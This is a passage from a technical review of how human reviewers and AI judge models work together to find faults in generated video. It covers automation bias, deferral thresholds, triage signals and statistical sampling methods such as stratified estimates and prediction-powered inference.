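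Sensitivity was 98.8% with the boxes and 86.4% without them. The average reading time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7, a saving of 23%, compared with 89% in Spada and colleagues' trial. Both sensitivity figures are probably too high, because the list of lesions came from the two readings. When the readers disagreed, a third doctor decided who was right, but a lesion that both readers missed never got onto the list.

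Although the doctors were free to look anywhere, every lesion they recorded with SEE-AI's help already had a box around it. They found no unboxed lesions, so u in the formula was zero.

The study can't show how much of this was automation bias. The assisted readings missed 18 of the 1,550 lesions, and some of those may have had boxes that the doctor dismissed, so there were at most 18 known chances to find an unflagged lesion. Bubbles, debris or the edge of the picture partly hid many of the 18, but the other doctor had found them all without boxes.

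Miyazono and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to the boxes, which let the doctors concentrate on suspicious areas. This could also lead doctors to pay less attention to everything else, though that hardly matters when recall is as high as SEE-AI's. But if a judge model flagged only half of the faults in a generated video, reviewers who behaved the same way would miss the other half while believing they had watched everything.

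### Annotators who did add what the software missed

Reviewers don't always check only the flagged segments. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators drew boxes around faces in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. One missed face can reveal someone's identity, so the annotators had to check every frame.

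There were three groups of 26 annotators, and each person annotated 24 videos. One group had no suggestions. Another started from high-precision suggestions, which were usually right but left out more faces. The third started from high-recall suggestions, which covered more faces but included more false boxes.

| Group | Hours per video | F1 of suggestions alone | F1 after human work |
|---|---|---|---|
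| No suggestions | 1.05 | – | 94.5% |
| High-precision suggestions | 0.91 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| High-recall suggestions | 0.73 | 90.9% | 96.8% |

High-recall and high-precision suggestions both saved time and improved the result. The high-recall suggestions started out worse, but annotators who used them finished sooner and had higher recall than those who used the high-precision ones. This is because an annotator can delete a false track with two clicks, but may need to draw a new box for a missing face and adjust it over many frames.

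The annotators with high-precision suggestions must have added many missing faces, since deleting a few false boxes could hardly have raised F1 that much. Perhaps they found more unflagged targets than the SEE-AI readers did because a face is easy to recognise even without a box. By contrast, when a kettle is missing from a counter in a generated video, reviewers have nothing to draw a box around.

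Xu and colleagues then had everyone annotate 12 more videos without suggestions. The group that had worked with high-precision suggestions for two to three weeks was slower than both other groups, mainly because of its less experienced members. It also had lower recall than the group that had used high-recall suggestions, mainly because of its veterans. These annotators may have come to regard the software's incomplete boxes as the expected standard. If video reviewers learn in the same way, those who work with a judge model that never flags liquids could stop checking liquids, even in videos they later review alone.

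The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of precision and recall, because the two sets of suggestions came from different tracking programs. Xu and colleagues designed the high-recall program for human annotators, and it removed very short tracks, which people in pilot tests had found tedious to correct. The other was a standard program built to run without people. The correct answers could also omit a face that nearly everyone missed, because they came from the annotators' own submissions. Each video had equal numbers of manual and assisted submissions, and an expert did a final review.

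### Wrong advice about deepfakes

Whether reviewers accept false flags is easier to study when the aid gives a simple verdict. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments in which 15,016 participants tried to tell deepfakes from authentic videos. In the part with advice, participants estimated the chance that a video was fake, then saw a detection model's prediction and could change their answer.

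*Diverse Misinformation* (Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues, 2022) reports that people alone were right 66% of the time, the model 65%, and people who saw the model's prediction 73%. The average improved because people and the model made different mistakes. But when the prediction was wrong, it often made people less accurate, even though they had already given their own answer.

Seeing the prediction also did little to help people learn what to look for. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data to see how well people used seven features of the videos, including blur, darkness and a flickering face. Unaided people left more information unused in the flickering face than in any other feature, and it was the feature the model used best. People used it somewhat better after seeing the prediction, but still far less than the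 model did. Timestamped evidence might direct people to the flicker, which a percentage alone doesn't do, but neither study tested this.

People reject good advice as well as accepting bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 collections of human decisions, including the deepfake judgements and several kinds of medical diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. People mostly stuck with their first decision. A reviewer who has watched the tea video and found nothing wrong might likewise dismiss a correct flag on the kettle.

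### Labels that people correct instead of creating

Anchoring on proposed boundaries is harder to detect, because an event may not start at an exact moment. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and labeled each segment as normal or abnormal (a crime, an accident or a catastrophe). Each volunteer annotated five videos from scratch and five with segments that software had proposed. They had to watch each video in full before annotating it.

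The proposals reduced the average time per video from 190 seconds to 146. To measure accuracy, Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's segments with a consensus of the six people who had annotated that video. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, assisted annotations scored 0.64 and unassisted ones 0.63. Assisted annotators also agreed more with each other (0.67 compared with 0.62). Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the proposals made people more consistent without distorting their judgement.

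That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the proposals, so any bias they shared would also have shifted the consensus they were judged against. For example, the software might propose that the fault with the spoon in the tea video starts at 0:13.0, a second too early.

| Annotators | Start times they mark |
|---|---|
| Three with the proposal | 0:13.0, 0:13.0, 0:13.0 |
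| Three without it | 0:13.2, 0:14.0, 0:14.4 |

If the consensus requires a majority of four of the six annotators, it puts the start of the fault at 0:13.2, when the fourth person has marked it. By that standard, the assisted annotators are only 0.2 seconds off, and two of the three unassisted annotators look much worse, even though one of those two chose exactly the right moment. A majority of the unassisted annotators alone would have put the start at 0:14.0 and revealed the error.

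A consensus drawn only from unassisted annotators would make a fairer standard. A more direct test would give half of the annotators proposals that start a second early and the other half proposals that start a second late. If the two groups' final start times differed by two seconds, the annotators would have copied the proposals, and if they were the same, the proposals would have had no effect. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that proposals can steer annotators towards the software's boundaries.

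*X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a similar arrangement for generated video. XPeng generates driving scenes as seen by seven cameras and uses them to test and train its driving software. A VLM flags possible faults in each camera's video and gives each a category, a range of frames and boxes around the affected area. Annotators then accept, correct or reject each one.

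XPeng had the same five annotators work on 150 generated videos from scratch and from these proposals. The work took two days in total from scratch and one day with the proposals. XPeng doesn't report how many faults the annotators found in each condition, so we can't tell whether they were just as thorough in half the time or stopped looking for faults the VLM hadn't proposed. If they saw the same videos twice, memory could also have made the second round faster.

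XPeng did test the VLM's overall scores against human scores. People had a preference between two versions of the generator on 28 scenes, and the VLM preferred the same version on 20 of them (71%). Always choosing the newer version would have matched people on 17. This comparison doesn't measure recall, because a model can pick the better of two videos after finding only a few of the faults in each.

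The corrected annotations go back into the VLM's training data. This should reduce its false flags, because annotators reject those explicitly. But if the VLM overlooks cars that change shape behind a lorry, and the annotators don't add the fault, those scenes will enter the training data labelled as free of it. XPeng has people check a sample of the finished annotations, which could catch such gaps if the checkers watch the videos without relying on the existing labels.

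### Remedies and where researchers have tried them

None of these studies tested a remedy for automation bias with people looking for faults in generated video. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

| Remedy | Nearest evidence | Use with generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the flags | Deepfakes, medical images and other yes/no decisions | No test |
| Planted faults | Catch trials for careless raters | Wang and colleagues screened raters this way, but didn't measure missed flags |
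| Random unflagged segments | No direct test | No test |
| Flags tuned for recall | Faces in video and capsule endoscopy | Yadav and colleagues tuned flags, but without reviewers |

If reviewers watch the video and note its faults before they see any flags, the flags can't draw their attention away during that viewing. Suppose a reviewer notices half of all faults this way, whether or not the model has flagged them. The flags then give a second chance with the rest. If p is the share noticed at first and a is the chance of accepting a correct flag on a fault missed the first time, then

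share found = p + (1 − p) × r × a

With p at 0.5, r at 0.6 and a at 0.95, the reviewer finds 78.5% of the faults. If reviewers accept only 34% of the correct flags that contradict their first judgement, as in Berger and colleagues' data, the share falls to 60%. The figure for video may be between the two, since a reviewer can replay a flagged segment and see the spoon pass through the china, rather than having to trust a verdict without evidence.

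Berger and colleagues propose avoiding that second decision. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In all 10 collections of existing decisions, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but disagreed with it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The method needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the collection.

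The method depends on the AI usually being right. Compared with giving advice, it gained 10.4 points when the AI was correct and lost 11.9 when the AI was wrong, so by a rough calculation the AI has to be right more than 53% of the time for the method to do better than advice. In the collections, the AI was right 77% of the time. Only one of the four VLMs that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested on simulated physics was clearly above 53%. The method also doesn't help when the first person and the AI both miss a fault, because nobody looks again at a video that both have passed.

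A test of having reviewers judge a video before they see the flags also needs a comparison group that gets a second look without flags. Otherwise, a researcher might attribute to the flags changes that would have happened anyway. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged deepfakes, received feedback on their answers and judged again, with no advice from a model. In one collection their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.2%, but they reversed 32.9% of their judgements, and some of the new answers were wrong.

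Planting faults is a direct way to measure u. Suppose an editor adds 20 known faults to unflagged stretches of video and a reviewer notices 8. The estimate of u is 40%, but with only 20 faults the true value could plausibly lie between about 19% and 64%. Planting may also make people search harder, since Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. The planted faults have to be as hard to notice as natural ones. A crudely erased object would be easier to spot than the rising tea, so the estimate of u would be too high.

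Mixing random unflagged segments into the queue, without marking which segments have flags, gives the reviewer a reason to examine everything closely. But the reviewer finds few additional faults this way. If r is 0.6 and the reviewer sees 10% of the unflagged footage and notices half of the faults in it, the share of all faults found rises only from 57% to 59%. The random segments are more useful for estimating how many faults the flags miss.

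Of the remedies, tuning the flags for recall has the best evidence from real work. Xu and colleagues' high-recall suggestions saved time and improved recall. Miyazono and colleagues set SEE-AI's threshold low, and the doctors finished sooner even though 63.4% of its boxes were false. The formula shows why this can work for flags-only review. If a lower threshold raises r from 0.6 to 0.8, the reviewer finds more faults as long as c stays above about 71%, because 0.8 × 0.71 is roughly the original 57%.

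False flags take longer to rule out when each one needs a replay. A doctor can dismiss a bubble at a glance, and an annotator can delete a false face with two clicks, but a reviewer has to watch a segment to decide whether a spoon touched the china. Yadav and colleagues' best harness produced 4.5 flags per 6.5-second clip. At that rate, a two-minute video would have about 83 flags, which would take about 14 minutes to check at ten seconds each, long enough to watch the whole video seven times. The clips in that study contained many faults, so a cleaner video should produce fewer flags, but for short videos of this kind a high-recall list may save no time.

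## Choosing which videos and segments people should watch

A developer testing a video generator may have thousands of videos but only enough reviewers to watch a tenth of them. *Triage* means deciding which videos or segments to review, and the right choice depends on the purpose. A studio that wants to repair its videos should watch the ones most likely to be faulty. A developer who wants to know what share of a generator's videos are faulty needs a random sample, because checking only suspicious videos would overestimate that share.

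### Signals for ranking videos

To find as many faults as possible, reviewers can start at the top of a ranked list. Five signals could produce the ranking, and each can fail when the judge model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

| Signal | What people watch first | What happens if the judge model is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | Videos with the worst scores | The faulty video has a good score |
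| Uncertainty | Videos the model is least sure about | The model reports no doubt |
| Disagreement | Videos that several judge models score differently | The models share the mistake |
| Severity if missed | Videos whose faults would do the most harm | A tiny estimated chance of a fault outweighs the harm |
| Novelty | Videos unlike those people have already labelled | The video looks familiar, so it goes to the bottom |

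How well ranking by low score works depends heavily on the model. *VGI-Bench* (2026), which tests visual intelligence in video generators, compared several judge models with human annotations, using a measure on which a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash got 0.803, GPT-5 mini 0.690 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.478, so a reviewer would have done slightly better picking videos at random than using Claude Haiku 4.5. Some models can't rank videos at all. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) left InternVL3-8B out of its comparison of physics judges because the model reported no errors on any video.

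A model's stated confidence can be an even worse guide. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), a language model predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the description gave no information about the die's bias, the model's average confidence was 91 out of 100. With a weak hint, the predictions were equally bad, but average confidence fell to 0.4. When the description gave the bias almost exactly, the predictions were nearly perfect and average confidence was 15. Sending the low-confidence cases to people worked no better than sending random ones.

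Uncertainty also has two sources, and more labels help with only one. If a judge model is unsure whether the spoon went through the cup in the tea video, a person can settle it. But another label won't settle a disagreement among reviewers about whether a 2.5-second fault should fail a two-minute video. Lail estimates the two sources separately and sends people the cases where the model lacks knowledge. On 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, this removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, for the same number of new labels. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well. Both experiments used text.

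Disagreement between models is useful if they make different mistakes. *VERDICT* (2026) combined four programs that read diagrams of chemical structures. At least three agreed on 52.1% of the images, and their shared answer was right for 98.5% of those. Models that judge video may make more similar mistakes. In one example from *WorldJen* (2026), the VLM judges ranked videos the wrong way round on inertial consistency, meaning whether objects keep moving as their momentum requires. A reviewer who checked only the cases where judges disagreed would have missed this one.

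Choosing videos by how much people disagree can fail in the same way. *GenVideoLens* (2026), which collects human annotations of AI-generated videos, sends a video to two experts if the gap between yes and no votes is at most 20% of the total. With ten annotators, a video with a six-to-four split goes to the experts, but a video where only one annotator reports the rising tea does not.

One way to choose what people watch first is to multiply the severity of a possible fault by its estimated probability. Suppose a fault in a robot video has a severity of 50, and a harmless-looking flicker in an advertisement has a severity of 1. If the judge model puts the chance of the robot fault at 1% and of the flicker at 90%, the products are 0.5 and 0.9, so people watch the advertisement first. A safer rule for robot videos would be to have people watch every segment in which the gripper touches something,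 whatever the model's estimate.

Choosing videos by novelty avoids relying on the judge model's scores. Software can compare each video's embedding with those of videos people have already labelled, and show people the most distant ones first. This should help when a generator starts producing an unfamiliar kind of scene. It would do little to flag the tea video, which looks like any other kitchen scene.

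### Letting the model settle the clear cases

A ranking doesn't tell reviewers how far down the list to go. In *deferral*, the judge model settles the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the threshold from human labels or known answers. Their judge models assess text, but the same steps could apply to video:

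1. People label a random sample of videos, and the judge model gives each one a verdict and a confidence.
2. For a possible threshold, the developer counts the verdicts at or above it, m, and the wrong ones among them, w.
3. Since w/m may be low by luck, the developer calculates an upper bound R on the true error rate.
4. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which R, there and at every stricter threshold, stays within the target.

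For 95% confidence, R is the error rate at which w or fewer mistakes would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ (k = 0 to w) C(m, k) · Rᵏ · (1 − R)^(m − k) = 0.05

Suppose the target error rate is 10%. If 12 of 200 verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 6% and R is just under 10%, so the threshold passes. If 16 are wrong, the observed rate is 8%, but R is about 12%, so the threshold fails. If 2 of 40 are wrong, R is about 15%, so a small set of labels may not justify any threshold.

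Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled comparisons of text summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with people. Their method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, and the models settled 55.7% of the comparisons. Without the calculation, accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target only 42% of the time.

Developers should also avoid testing a threshold on the labels they used to choose it. *VERDICT* tested its rules on the same labels used to choose them, and warns that its 98.5% figure is therefore too optimistic. The statistical lower bound for that figure is 94.0%.

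A model can have a low error rate and still send no faulty videos to people. If 5% of a collection is faulty, a model that confidently calls every video plausible is wrong 5% of the time, so it meets the 10% target even though it sends nothing for human review and misses every fault. A developer who cares about missed faults should therefore also label a set of faulty videos and measure how many the model would accept without human review.

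The threshold may also stop working when the model is given less of the video. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about real videos. A confidence threshold reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, with the model answering 63.7% of the questions. When the model received 6 frames instead of up to 18, its median confidence stayed at 0.9. The same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, with the model answering 53.7% of the questions, so Ortiz's conclusion that the model can't recognize when it lacks evidence seems slightly too strong. But these questions were about ordinary events, and a fault that falls between two sampled frames leaves no evidence that could lower the model's confidence.

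Another option is to judge a model's answer by the visual evidence for it instead of the model's confidence. *SIEVES* (2026) scores this evidence to decide whether to accept answers to questions about images. A similar tool for video could accept a flag without review if the evidence shows the fault clearly, and send it to a reviewer if the evidence is vague.

*CineForge* (2026) applies abstention to generated video. It presents a team of AI agents that makes long story videos and a separate judge model, CineScope-Metric, that scores them on 20 criteria. The judge looks at the complete video and at windows of 150 and 30 seconds. Before scoring a window, it decides whether the window contains enough evidence for the criterion. If not, it leaves the window out of the average:

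average = Σ a·d·s / Σ a·d

Here s is a window's score from 0 to 5, d is its length, and a is 1 if the window counts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge gives two of the tea video's four 30-second windows continuity scores of 4 and 2, and finds too little evidence to score the other two. The average is 3, but it would be 1.5 if the unscored windows counted as zeros.

The developers set the confidence and abstention thresholds using human ratings of videos from 15 scripts, then froze them before testing the judge on videos from 15 other scripts. On the new videos, the judge's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.710. The criteria cover storytelling, such as whether events have visible consequences, so this result doesn't show that the thresholds would work for judging physical faults.

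Leaving out a window is fairer than giving it a zero, but it can hide a problem. If a 30-second window starting at 1:00 shows a counter without a kettle, the judge may decide that there is nothing to assess. *CineForge* therefore calls for reporting exclusion and abstention rates alongside the scores. For triage, a list of the omitted windows for people to watch would be more useful. Badshah and colleagues mark their unresolved cases for human review, but nobody reviews them in the experiments, so neither study shows how well people and the model would do together.

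### Estimating how common faults are

If people watch a random sample of the videos that a judge model didn't flag, they can find faults the model confidently missed and estimate how many videos are faulty in total. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 videos and people have time to watch 150. They watch 75 random flagged videos and find 60 faulty, then watch 75 random unflagged videos and find 15 faulty. At those rates, about 80 of the 100 flagged videos and 180 of the 900 unflagged videos are faulty, or 260 in total.

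Half of the videos they watched are faulty, but 50% is far too high for the whole collection, because flagged videos make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the collection. The estimate has to weight each group by its real size:

share faulty = (100/1,000) × (60/75) + (900/1,000) × (15/75) = 0.08 + 0.18 = 26%

About 80 of the flagged videos and 180 of the rest were faulty, so the model flagged only about 31% of the faulty videos (80 of 260). A developer who checked only the flagged videos would know that 80% of the flags were right, but not that the model had missed most of the faulty videos.

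The sampling error depends on how many videos people watched in each group:

standard error = √( Σ W² · (1 − n/N) · p(1 − p)/(n − 1) )

W is the group's share of the collection, N is the number of videos in the group, n is the number watched, and p is the share of watched videos that were faulty. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 34%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged videos. The flags could plausibly have caught anywhere from just over 20% to just over 40% of the faulty videos.

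Dividing the 150 viewings differently would serve one aim better and the other worse. The table is based on the assumption that 80% of the flagged videos and 20% of the others are faulty.

| Flagged videos watched | Unflagged videos watched | Faulty videos found, on average | 95% margin of error for the share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90 | ±10 points |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | ±8 points |
| 15 | 135 | 39 | ±6 points |

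These margins don't include mistakes by viewers, who miss some faults even in videos they watch in full. If viewers noticed only half of the faulty unflagged videos, there would actually be about 360 of them. Then 44% of all the videos would be faulty, and the flags would have caught only 18% of the faulty ones. Watching more videos in the same way wouldn't correct for these misses.

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, audited automatic labels for harmful content, such as violence, in generated video. Fifty people judged 790 chunks, each less than a second long. The sample combined every chunk from 70 complete videos with 150 chunks labelled harmful by the software and 150 labelled harmless. After weighting, the labels had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 82.8% when borderline chunks counted as harmful. When those chunks counted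 as safe, precision fell to 81.4% and recall rose to 87.1%. Because this choice changed precision by about 15 points, an audit of physical faults would also need a clear rule for doubtful cases.

### Combining many model scores with a few human labels

The audit above uses the judge model only to sort videos into two groups. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead starts with the model's scores for a large collection and uses a small number of human labels to correct them:

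estimate = λ × (average model score for the unlabelled videos) + average of (human label − λ × model score) for the labelled videos

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At zero, it uses only the human labels.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 videos. People label a random 150 and find that 30% are faulty. The judge model flags 14% of those 150 but only 10% of the other 9,850, which suggests that the sample happens to contain more faulty videos than the collection. A λ of 0.6 suits flags as accurate as those in the previous example, and gives

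0.6 × 10% + (30% − 0.6 × 14%) = 27.6%

A biased model doesn't bias the estimate. If the model flags too many videos, it does so in both groups, and the second part of the formula subtracts the excess that the first part adds. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this on comparisons of machine translation systems. With one automatic metric, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time contained it only about 30% of the time. After correction with human labels, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human labels alone.

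The number of labels the method saves depends on the correlation, r, between the model's scores and people's scores across videos. When the unlabelled videos far outnumber the labelled ones, the method saves a fraction of about r² of the labels. PhyJudge-9B's low average bias on PhyGround therefore would not guarantee a saving.

For generated video, a judge model may save only a small share of the human labels. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with human annotations of 1,146 videos and found correlations of 0.37 for physical plausibility and 0.31 for continuity over time. The share of labels saved is the square of the correlation, or about 14% and 10% here. About 130 plausibility labels combined with the model's scores would be as informative as 150 labels alone. A judge model with a correlation of 0.7 would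 save almost half. When comparing two generators, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the humans' score differences on the same prompts, as Gao and colleagues show.

The method also has conditions:

- The labelled videos must be a random sample of the collection. Labels from the most suspicious videos would need weights, as in the audit.
- The model must not have trained on the labelled videos, since it would probably do better on them than on the rest.
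- There must be enough labels. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard test could find differences that didn't exist too often when labels were few. They offer a permutation test as a safer choice.
- The human labels have to be right. If people and the model both miss rising liquids, so does the estimate.

Gao and colleagues tested only translation and noted that other tasks still need testing. Angelopoulos and colleagues used data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. Neither group tested the method on faults in generated video.

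### Choosing segments within one video

Ranking can also determine which parts of a single video to check. Cao and colleagues tested this with an automatic checker instead of a person. Their generator makes a five-second video in seven chunks, and a small network uses the generator's internal signals to select which chunks a slower VLM should examine. Without checks, viewers would see an average of 46 harmful frames per unsafe video. With a small number of checks, they would see 2.4 if the network selected the chunks, compared with 37 if the chunks were selected at random.

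The ranking was much less useful on unfamiliar material. When the prompts never mentioned anything harmful, viewers would see 3.3 harmful frames with ranked checks and 6.2 with random ones.

Reviewers need segments long enough to understand. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which is about software that outlines objects in images, notes that sending people individual uncertain pixels produces fragments that may be impractical to review. Individual video frames would cause the same problem, so a tool should join neighbouring flagged frames into one segment.

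The weighted estimate also works for segments, but it then gives the share of faulty *segments*. If one of the twelve ten-second segments in a two-minute video has a fault, a random segment has only a one-in-twelve chance of showing it. To estimate the share of faulty *videos*, people have to watch some videos in full. The segments should also come from many different videos.

To judge drift, a reviewer needs to see two distant segments together, but a video with 12 segments has 66 possible pairs, and a ten-minute video with 60 segments has 1,770.

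Random pairs would often miss the change. Suppose the face is visible throughout, but the difference is clear only when a segment from before 1:20 is compared with one from after 1:40. Eight segments come before 1:20 and two come after 1:40, so 16 of the 66 possible pairs (24%) would show the change. Pairing the first clear view of each person with the last would show it every time. For an object that leaves the frame, the better pair is the last view before the absence and the first view of the same place afterwards. A few random pairs are still worth adding, because a face might change mid-video and then change back.

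Islam and Song's rating page is the closest example of showing people distant moments together. It showed clips from two long segments next to two answers, with the differences between the answers underlined. Raters typically took 7 to 11 minutes per comparison. A tool for generated video could similarly mark the kettle's place on the counter in both views. But without a question to guide the choice of clips, a tool for detecting drift would have to pair views of every important person and object, including those that seem unchanged.
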